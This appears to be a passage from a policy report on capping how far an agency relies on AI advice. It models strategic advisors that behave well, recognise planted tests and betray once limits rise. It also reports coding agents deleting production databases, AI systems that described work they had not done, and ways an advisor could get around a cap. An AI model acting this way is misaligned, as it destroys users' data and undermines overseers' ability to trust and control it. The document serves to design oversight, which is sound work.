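Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), found that managers who more often overrode a job test hired workers who left sooner. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled many experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

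Discretion of this kind is a poor substitute for a cap because people don't use it selectively against dangerous advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, describe experts who reject accurate recommendations and accept wrong ones, even when the AI's advice comes with a confidence level or an explanation. They also stress the time experts spend on advice that contradicts their own judgment, which has led some organisations to abandon their tools. They propose an advisor that offers advice only when it is worth the interruption.

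A formal cap can also discount advice that people would have discounted anyway. Suppose the doctor with the X-ray thinks a patient has a 30% chance of being sick and the AI reports 99%. Her trust ceiling lowers that report to 79%, which raises her own estimate to about 61%, and she orders the tests. If she also distrusts the AI and gives the clipped report half its weight, her estimate rises only to about 45% and she sends the patient home. An organisation that clips reports should tell its staff that the figure they see already allows for a misaligned advisor.

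### Where AI advice is strong

A cap wastes more when the advice it limits is better. AI systems do some of their best work on problems with checkable answers. In November 2026, Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The commentator Zvi notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Anthropic also had AI agents look for ways to reduce measurable failures, such as deception, in other models, and the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers.

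A principal who can check an answer doesn't have to trust whoever supplied it, and so doesn't need a cap. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can give safety research tasks with an easily verified score even to AIs they don't trust. People still have to decide which scores are worth improving. Similarly, if part of the case for the agency's irreversible step is a calculation, the agency can verify that part and apply the cap only to the judgment that remains.

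The quality of a research proposal is much harder to verify, and AI advice on it has been weak. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models preferred the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that researchers felt strongly about and pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart.

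That left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and nearly all the other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different research questions. When they answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

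The researchers' choices aren't a perfect standard either, since their agreement was only 53% before the discussions. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that when a November 2026 rerun removed a shortcut that models could use, scores fell from one generation to the next, in some cases to below chance (about 50%). A model that reliably scores below chance has a consistent preference that differs from the researchers', which Zvi suggests could reflect a different philosophy of research.

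Results from other tests are mixed. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model chose experiments better than human experts did. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. In *rTaste* (2026), about three in five experiments proposed by larger models were worthwhile, but the models were worse at judging their own proposals. An advisor that can't rank its own ideas may confidently recommend the wrong one to its principal.

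An AI's account of its own work can also be unreliable. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions, and about 114 failed a scientific integrity check. Most often, the systems described work they hadn't done, and some gave figures that contradicted their own logs. The count is rough because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, checked the papers, including its own. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time.

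If the agency caps its reliance on broad judgments that nobody can check, it will probably waste less good advice than the advisor's record suggests. The 1,000 forecasts in that record all had checkable answers, and AI tends to be strongest on such questions. But these test results go out of date quickly, so the agency should estimate the waste again when a new model comes out.

### Rivals who trust more

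The cap may put the agency behind its competitors. Suppose 13 rivals have no cap, and each has a different advisor with the same 1-in-13 chance of being strategic. In a typical year, 12 of them gain 119 units and one loses 901. The agency gains 99, so it finishes behind 12 of its 13 rivals even though its policy is better on average. If customers or voters reward whoever is ahead, most of the winners will be organisations that took the risk and avoided the loss, and others will copy them.

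The pressure may grow as AI improves. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes a growing recognition that very strong forces will push people to hand power to AI, and he argues that not intending to do so isn't a plan. He is writing about superintelligent AI and the future of humanity, but an agency that means well and has no written rule faces a smaller version of the same problem.

The agency can reduce the pressure by capping only the few decisions that need it. It then earns 99 units a year while its luckiest rivals earn 119, so they would need 50 years to build a lead of 1,000. The argument for trust is stronger where a small lead is enough to win an entire market. In that case a cap may last only if every competitor has to follow it, as every national bank in the United States has to follow the limit on lending to a single borrower. A common rule also helps if the rivals all use the same model,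 because without a cap one betrayal could ruin all of them at once.

The comparison also changes if the agency faces a similar step every year. Over ten years, an honest advisor would earn the agency 200 units more without the cap. A strategic advisor that betrayed the agency in the first year would leave it 1,891 units worse off than with the cap, because the agency would lose the 1,000 units and then go without advice. At odds of 12 to 1 that the advisor is honest, having no cap is better by about 39 units on average. This may be the best numerical argument against the cap, but it assumes that the agency can survive the betrayal and detects it immediately. If the agency took two years to notice and was betrayed again in the meantime, having the cap would be better by about 30 units.

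### Delay and surprising advice

The sums also leave out any harm from refusing the step, and sometimes waiting does irreversible damage. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated protected network in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for around $50. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is urging organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. An agency that spent a month confirming an AI's security warning could be attacked before it finished.

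The agency can include the loss from refusing sound advice in its calculation. At 12 to 1, it should accept a possible loss of 1,000 units if following sound advice is worth more than about 83 units. The irreversible step gains 20 units, so the agency should accept it if refusing sound advice would also lose more than about 63.

A strategic advisor has a strong incentive to say there is no time to check, so the estimate of 63 has to come from somebody else. The agency can also decide in advance which emergency measures it will take on the advisor's word alone, and choose reversible ones, such as disconnecting a server for a day or installing a patch with a tested rollback procedure. Urgency is then a reason to take those measures quickly, but not a reason to take irreversible ones.

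A cap may also block the most valuable advice. As Wolczynski and colleagues point out, advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts the expert. The recommendations that people find hardest to accept might include a few worth far more than the rest, and a cap based on the usual gain would not account for them. Suppose most sound recommendations of irreversible steps gain 20 units but some gain 1,000. If more than about 1 in 15 were that valuable, the average gain would exceed 83 units and the cap would lose more than it saved.

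Some evidence suggests that little good AI advice goes unused, at least in research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers later published. In blinded reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. The study concludes that these were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. But the experts were rating expected success, and they could have undervalued an idea for the same reason that nobody had pursued it.

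People do accept surprising advice when they can check it. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproven for over 160 years, but a computer can verify each line of the proof whether or not anyone trusts its source. An agency that receives a startling recommendation can ask for something it can check too, such as an early consequence that it would not otherwise expect and can easily observe. If the advisor can't offer anything like that, the agency would be relying entirely on the advisor's character, and the 1,000 forecasts are little evidence of that.

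### Advisors that play it safe

Some good advice goes unused because the advisor never gives it. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who recommends either a safe or a risky option. If the principal takes the risky option, everyone sees whether it succeeds, and the expert's reputation for ability rises or falls accordingly. The safe option reveals nothing about the expert, so it leaves that reputation unchanged.

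Let S be what the expert gains from a visible success, F what it loses from a visible failure, and b any bonus it receives for success. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

F / (S + b + F).

With no bonus, the expert needs a 75% chance of success if F is three times S, and a 90% chance if F is nine times S. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that experts grow more cautious as their reputation rises if the damage from a failure grows enough relative to the reward for a success. Senior experts then propose risky options less often than junior experts do, but their risky proposals succeed more often. If the damage doesn't grow enough, the pattern can reverse.

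The model describes people with careers, and nobody has shown that AI advisors behave the same way. But a supplier that would lose its contract after one visible mistake has a similar reason to train its advisor to be overly cautious. The agency might not notice, because an advisor that always recommends the safe option keeps a spotless record.

A bonus for success makes the expert bolder. When F is nine times S, a bonus of twice S lowers the required chance of success from 90% to 75%. Requiring someone else's approval doesn't change the required chance in the model, because it makes a visible success and a visible failure less likely in the same proportion. The expert gives the same advice, but the principal acts on less of it and learns more slowly. So requiring outside confirmation need not make an advisor timid, but dismissing the advisor after any error might.

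The agency can match the penalty for an error to the decision. With no bonus, the formula gives the agency's own break-even point if the ratio of F to S equals the ratio of the agency's loss to its gain. For a routine decision that could gain 1 unit or lose 2, a failure should count twice as much as a success, so the advisor will recommend anything with at least a 67% chance of success. For the irreversible step, a failure should count 50 times as much, which sets the bar at 98%. If the agency applied the 50-fold penalty to routine decisions, it would never hear about options with a 90% chance of success, which it should take.

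## Apply, raise and withdraw the cap over time

The agency can put its limits in one written policy so that staff don't have to redo the calculations for each of the advisor's recommendations. The policy sorts decisions by how much the agency could lose and whether it could undo them.

| Decision | How far the advisor's word counts | Confirmation required | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
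| Reversible, up to 2 units at risk | Staff follow it | None, apart from a monthly sample | Head of the unit |
| Reversible, 2 to 6 units at risk | Staff follow it | One official writes down a view before seeing the advice | Department director |
| Reversible, 6 to 300 units at risk | Enough for a pilot with 6 units at risk | One independent confirmer for anything larger | Chief executive and finance director together |
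| Irreversible, or over 300 units at risk | It is only a proposal to examine | Two confirmers, at least one from outside, with a tested catch rate high enough for the ratio of loss to gain | The governing board, after a 30-day wait |
| Emergency measures on a list of reversible steps | Staff act at once | Review within a day | Nobody may add to the list during an emergency |
| Changes to the advisor's access, records or reviewers, or to this policy | None | Evidence that doesn't come from the advisor | Nobody |

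Six units is three times the largest stake at which the agency has checked the advisor's advice, and 300 is 15% of the agency's reserves. Two other limits apply in every row. The possible loss must not exceed 12 times the possible gain unless a confirmer has justified a higher ratio. The influence budget of 120 units also covers everything still awaiting a result, so the agency can have at most 20 recommendations of 6 units outstanding at once.

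The table covers only advice to act. Advice to hold back needs no confirmation for the first 30 days, because a needless pause of that length loses about 1 unit, while a missed warning could lose 1,000. A longer pause needs support from a source other than the advisor.

Replacing the payment system belongs in the fourth row, no matter how good the advisor's record is. If the agency keeps the old system running for two years, the possible loss drops to 155 units. The replacement then moves to the third row, where one confirmer is enough.

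### A routine task with access to everything

The right row depends on the task and on what the advisor's access would let it do. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. Those firms lost bookings, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect cars.

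Leib (2026) gives the founder's account in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. Its login details didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The deletion also erased the live data and the volume's backups, in about nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but nothing in the reports suggests anything worse than a mistake.

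Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains the failure from Railway's side. The agent found a token on the user's computer that gave it access to the whole account, far more than the task needed. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. PocketOS got its data back only because Railway keeps off-site disaster backups, whether or not customers ask for them. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway now allows 48 hours to undo any deletion.

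In the agency's table, the task would have been in the first row and the deletion in the fourth. Cursor's published advice already favoured human approval for privileged operations, and the agent's instructions seem to have told it never to guess, but the token still allowed the deletion. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The agency can go further and give its advisor no credentials that would allow an irreversible step.

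The developer Alexey Grigorev had a similar experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It ran a command that destroyed the setup of two websites, including 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he was counting on as backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Grigorev admitted relying too much on the agent, and he now runs destructive commands himself.

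### What may raise a limit

shyanming, in *Earned, Not Configured*, separates a ceiling set by policy from a level underneath it that the record sets. The agency's 300-unit maximum is a ceiling, and it should change only when the agency's reserves do. The 6-unit limit is a level, which the right evidence can raise. More easy successes can't raise it, because a strategic advisor would produce them too.

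Success at a higher verified stake can justify raising the cap. One good result at 6 units might be luck, so the agency could require ten in a row before it raises the cap to 18. An advisor that is right only 70% of the time on decisions of that size would have a 2.8% chance of passing. But an agency that makes five such decisions a year would need two years for each increase, and a strategic advisor that waits for a higher cap before giving bad advice would still pass.

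Tests that the advisor doesn't recognise could raise the 12-to-1 limit itself. Suppose the agency plants cases that seem to offer a chance to do serious damage, and a strategic advisor recognises nine out of ten as tests and reveals itself on the rest. After 14 clean results, the weight on a strategic advisor falls to 23% of its original value, and the limit rises to about 52 times the gain. If the advisor recognises 99 out of 100, the agency needs 142 clean results to reach 50 times the gain. If it recognises every test, clean results don't raise the limit at all.

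The agency won't know what share of its tests the advisor recognises. It can make them harder to recognise by using real decisions for which it already has the answer from a private source, since nothing about the question would then be artificial. Those decisions also have to look worth exploiting, because otherwise a strategic advisor would answer honestly even if it didn't recognise the test.

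Tools that read a model's internal states might provide direct evidence about the advisor's aims. If such a tool flagged 80% of strategic advisors and 5% of honest ones, a clean result would raise the limit from 12 to 57 times the gain. If it flagged only 70% of strategic advisors, the limit would rise to 38 times the gain. The detection rate for strategic advisors is hard to establish. Researchers can measure it only on models whose hidden aims they already know, usually because they put those aims there, and an aim that nobody intended might be harder to detect.

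Even with a limit of 57, the irreversible step would still need confirmation, because its 1,000 units are above the fixed maximum.

### Agents that earn autonomy by score

Some published schemes let AI agents earn wider permissions through their track record. Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each.

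| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

To move up, an agent must keep its overall score above the promotion threshold for the whole window. If its safety score drops below a separate floor, it moves down immediately. Without the floor, an agent that scored 60 for safety and 100 for everything else could still be in the top tier, because its average would be 92.

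AWS puts every new agent on probation regardless of its score, and one rule forbidding an action overrides any number of rules permitting it. AWS also enforces these rules outside the agent's software, which would have helped PocketOS. But the top tier gives full access, so an agent with a good enough score can eventually make every kind of decision.

A strategic advisor would probably pass. It would need only 150 actions if each of the three promotions took one clean window, and none of the five parts of the score measures how much was at stake. AWS does mix fake cases into live traffic, which would catch the advisor if it failed to recognise them. After a betrayal the advisor would lose its permissions at once, but the agency would already have lost the 1,000 units.

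The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) names its four levels after jobs, from intern to principal. An agent must spend at least 2, 4 and 8 weeks at the three lower levels, so it could reach the top in 14 weeks. By then it must have shown more than 99% accuracy with no critical incidents, passed adversarial testing and won the approval of a risk committee. A strategic advisor could meet the conditions on time, accuracy and incidents by behaving well. Only the testing might stop it, or the committee if its members ask for evidence beyond the track record.

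An agent also can't rise from junior to senior unless people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. That condition may be a weak safeguard even against ordinary mistakes, because a high acceptance rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is reading it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

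*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft technical standard, requires a person to approve any recommendation to widen an agent's authority, and a high score can only produce such a recommendation. Operators may make reductions automatic. Scores also drift back towards a neutral 0.5 while an agent is idle, so it can't earn a high score and keep it for later use. One of the five measures is less reassuring because it rewards an agent for succeeding on another attempt after the system refuses an action. A cooperative agent would adapt in that way, but so would one looking for a version of the request that gets through.

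### What lowers or resets a limit

The agency should not carry the old version's verified stakes over to a new model version. It could let the new version answer alongside the old one and act on its advice only in the first row until it has given 50 correct answers, enough by the earlier calculation to make an unreliable advisor very unlikely. This would take about six months at 100 decisions a year, or less if the agency also asked for forecasts it didn't need. The agency shouldn't reuse the 1,000 old questions, because the new model may have learned the outcomes in training. It also has to re-estimate the chance that the new version is a strategic advisor, since training could have changed the model's aims.

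None of this works if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. The contract should require advance notice of changes, and every answer should be labelled with the model version that produced it.

The advisor also needs new tests when its instructions change. In the AWS design, any change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers a set of tests that includes attempts to trick it into stealing data. One unauthorised action blocks the release. The agency should also review the policy table again whenever the tools change, because an advisor that gains the power to send payments can do damage it couldn't do before. A new domain resets the verified stake to zero in that domain only, because good advice about payment systems is weak evidence of how the advisor would handle a flood.

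An advisor with an error rate of 0.3% has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 decisions, so the agency shouldn't treat every mistake as a breach of trust. After a mistake, it can lower the limit to 2 units while someone other than the advisor looks for the cause. If a wrong figure in a database caused the mistake, and the advisor gets the right answer with the correct figure, the agency can restore the old limit. If nobody finds a cause within 30 days, the advisor starts again from the first row.

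The size of the decision the advisor got wrong also matters. If mistakes fall at random among 1,000 decisions, there is a 1% chance that the first one will be on one of the ten largest. An advisor whose only mistake was on one of those ten needs a much closer look than one that got a patrol schedule wrong.

### How approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those who had used it around ten times.

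Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise the agent, not necessarily a loss of oversight, and advises regulators against requiring approval of every action. That may be right for most software work, where people can test the result and undo it. But people have to interrupt the agent before it does the damage, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The data come from one company's product and mostly cover programming. Some users may also have been changing a default they never liked.

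In the same study, Anthropic's Claude models classified about a million actions by agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That category included sending an email to a customer, which the agency wouldn't count as irreversible. If people had to confirm only irreversible actions, they would be interrupted at most about eight times in 1,000 actions, so they might still read each request.

People seem to stop reading permission requests when the requests are frequent. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

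If the agency's confirmer caught bad advice at the testers' rate, the largest acceptable loss would rise only from 12 times the gain to about 14 times. At the automated check's rate, it would rise to 109 times. Neither rate applies directly to the agency, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk and the dangerous commands were much more obvious than a persuasive case for a bad policy. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

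Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed and 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger. Still, the agency would do better to have its officials review one complete plan than 60 separate steps.

Professional reviewers show a milder form of the same drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of this code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on it fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents may have improved in that time, which would justify some of the increase, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

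A manager could easily miss this drift because the reviews didn't get faster, and the typical wait for one rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The comments were little help either. Half of them had 11 words or fewer, so simple measures of wording had little to detect, according to a follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026).

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. The agency can easily adopt rotation, but long runs don't prove much when the advisor is good. If the advisor's error rate is 0.3%, there is a 74% chance that 100 recommendations in a row all deserve approval.

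### Ways around the cap

A manager who wants the new payment system could divide it into 170 contracts, each with 5.9 units at risk. Each contract would fit in the second row, but together they would put 1,003 units at risk. The agency should therefore add up the amounts at risk in all decisions that serve one purpose or would be worth little without each other. It can also check whether amounts cluster just below the limit. If the amounts in the second row were spread evenly from 2 to 6 units, about one in eight would be above 5.5, so if half are, somebody is probably fitting them to the limit.

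An advisor could bypass its limit by passing a task to an agent with wider permissions. AWS prevents this by giving each delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the delegation chain.

The advisor may also argue for an exception. The Cloud Security Alliance allows agents at its top level to ask for temporary extra privileges, and an honest agent may have a good reason to ask. The agency should let the advisor point out a problem with the rule, but a person should write the request, using evidence that didn't originate with the advisor. The board can decide in advance what evidence would justify an exception. Forethought proposes a similar step, in which an AI asks a company's chief executive to name the conditions for a pause. Each exception should cover one decision and leave the limit unchanged for later ones.

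Forethought's draft guidance would also have an advisor speak up when someone is about to make a very consequential decision too quickly or alone. Current models seldom did so in Forethought's informal trials. The agency can record whether its advisor's comments about process tend to call for more or less review of large decisions. If the advisor often asks for less and never for more, that is a reason to lower its cap.

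A cap can be in the policy without changing what anyone does. If the agency makes only one irreversible decision a year, five years without a refusal might just mean that the advice was sound. The agency can test whether the cap works by planting bad proposals and by having staff try to take a forbidden step with the advisor's credentials.

| What to count | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
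| Recommendations that review changed, by reviewer | The share halves, or stays at zero for a year | Rotate the reviewer and plant more bad proposals |
| Planted bad proposals that the reviewer caught | Two misses in a row | Suspend that reviewer's approvals until a retest |
| Decisions just under a limit | More than a quarter fall in the top eighth of the range | Add up related decisions and reclassify them |
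| Exceptions | The advisor drafted the case for one, or the same unit gets two in a year | The board reviews the unit's decisions |
| Forbidden steps attempted in a drill | One succeeds | Remove the access that allowed it |

A good reviewer would seldom trigger the two-miss rule. Someone who catches 90% of planted proposals would miss two in a row about once in 110 tests, or roughly every nine years with one test a month. Someone whose catch rate had fallen to 50% would miss two in a row after six months on average. If the agency expects a large decision within six months, it should run several tests beforehand.
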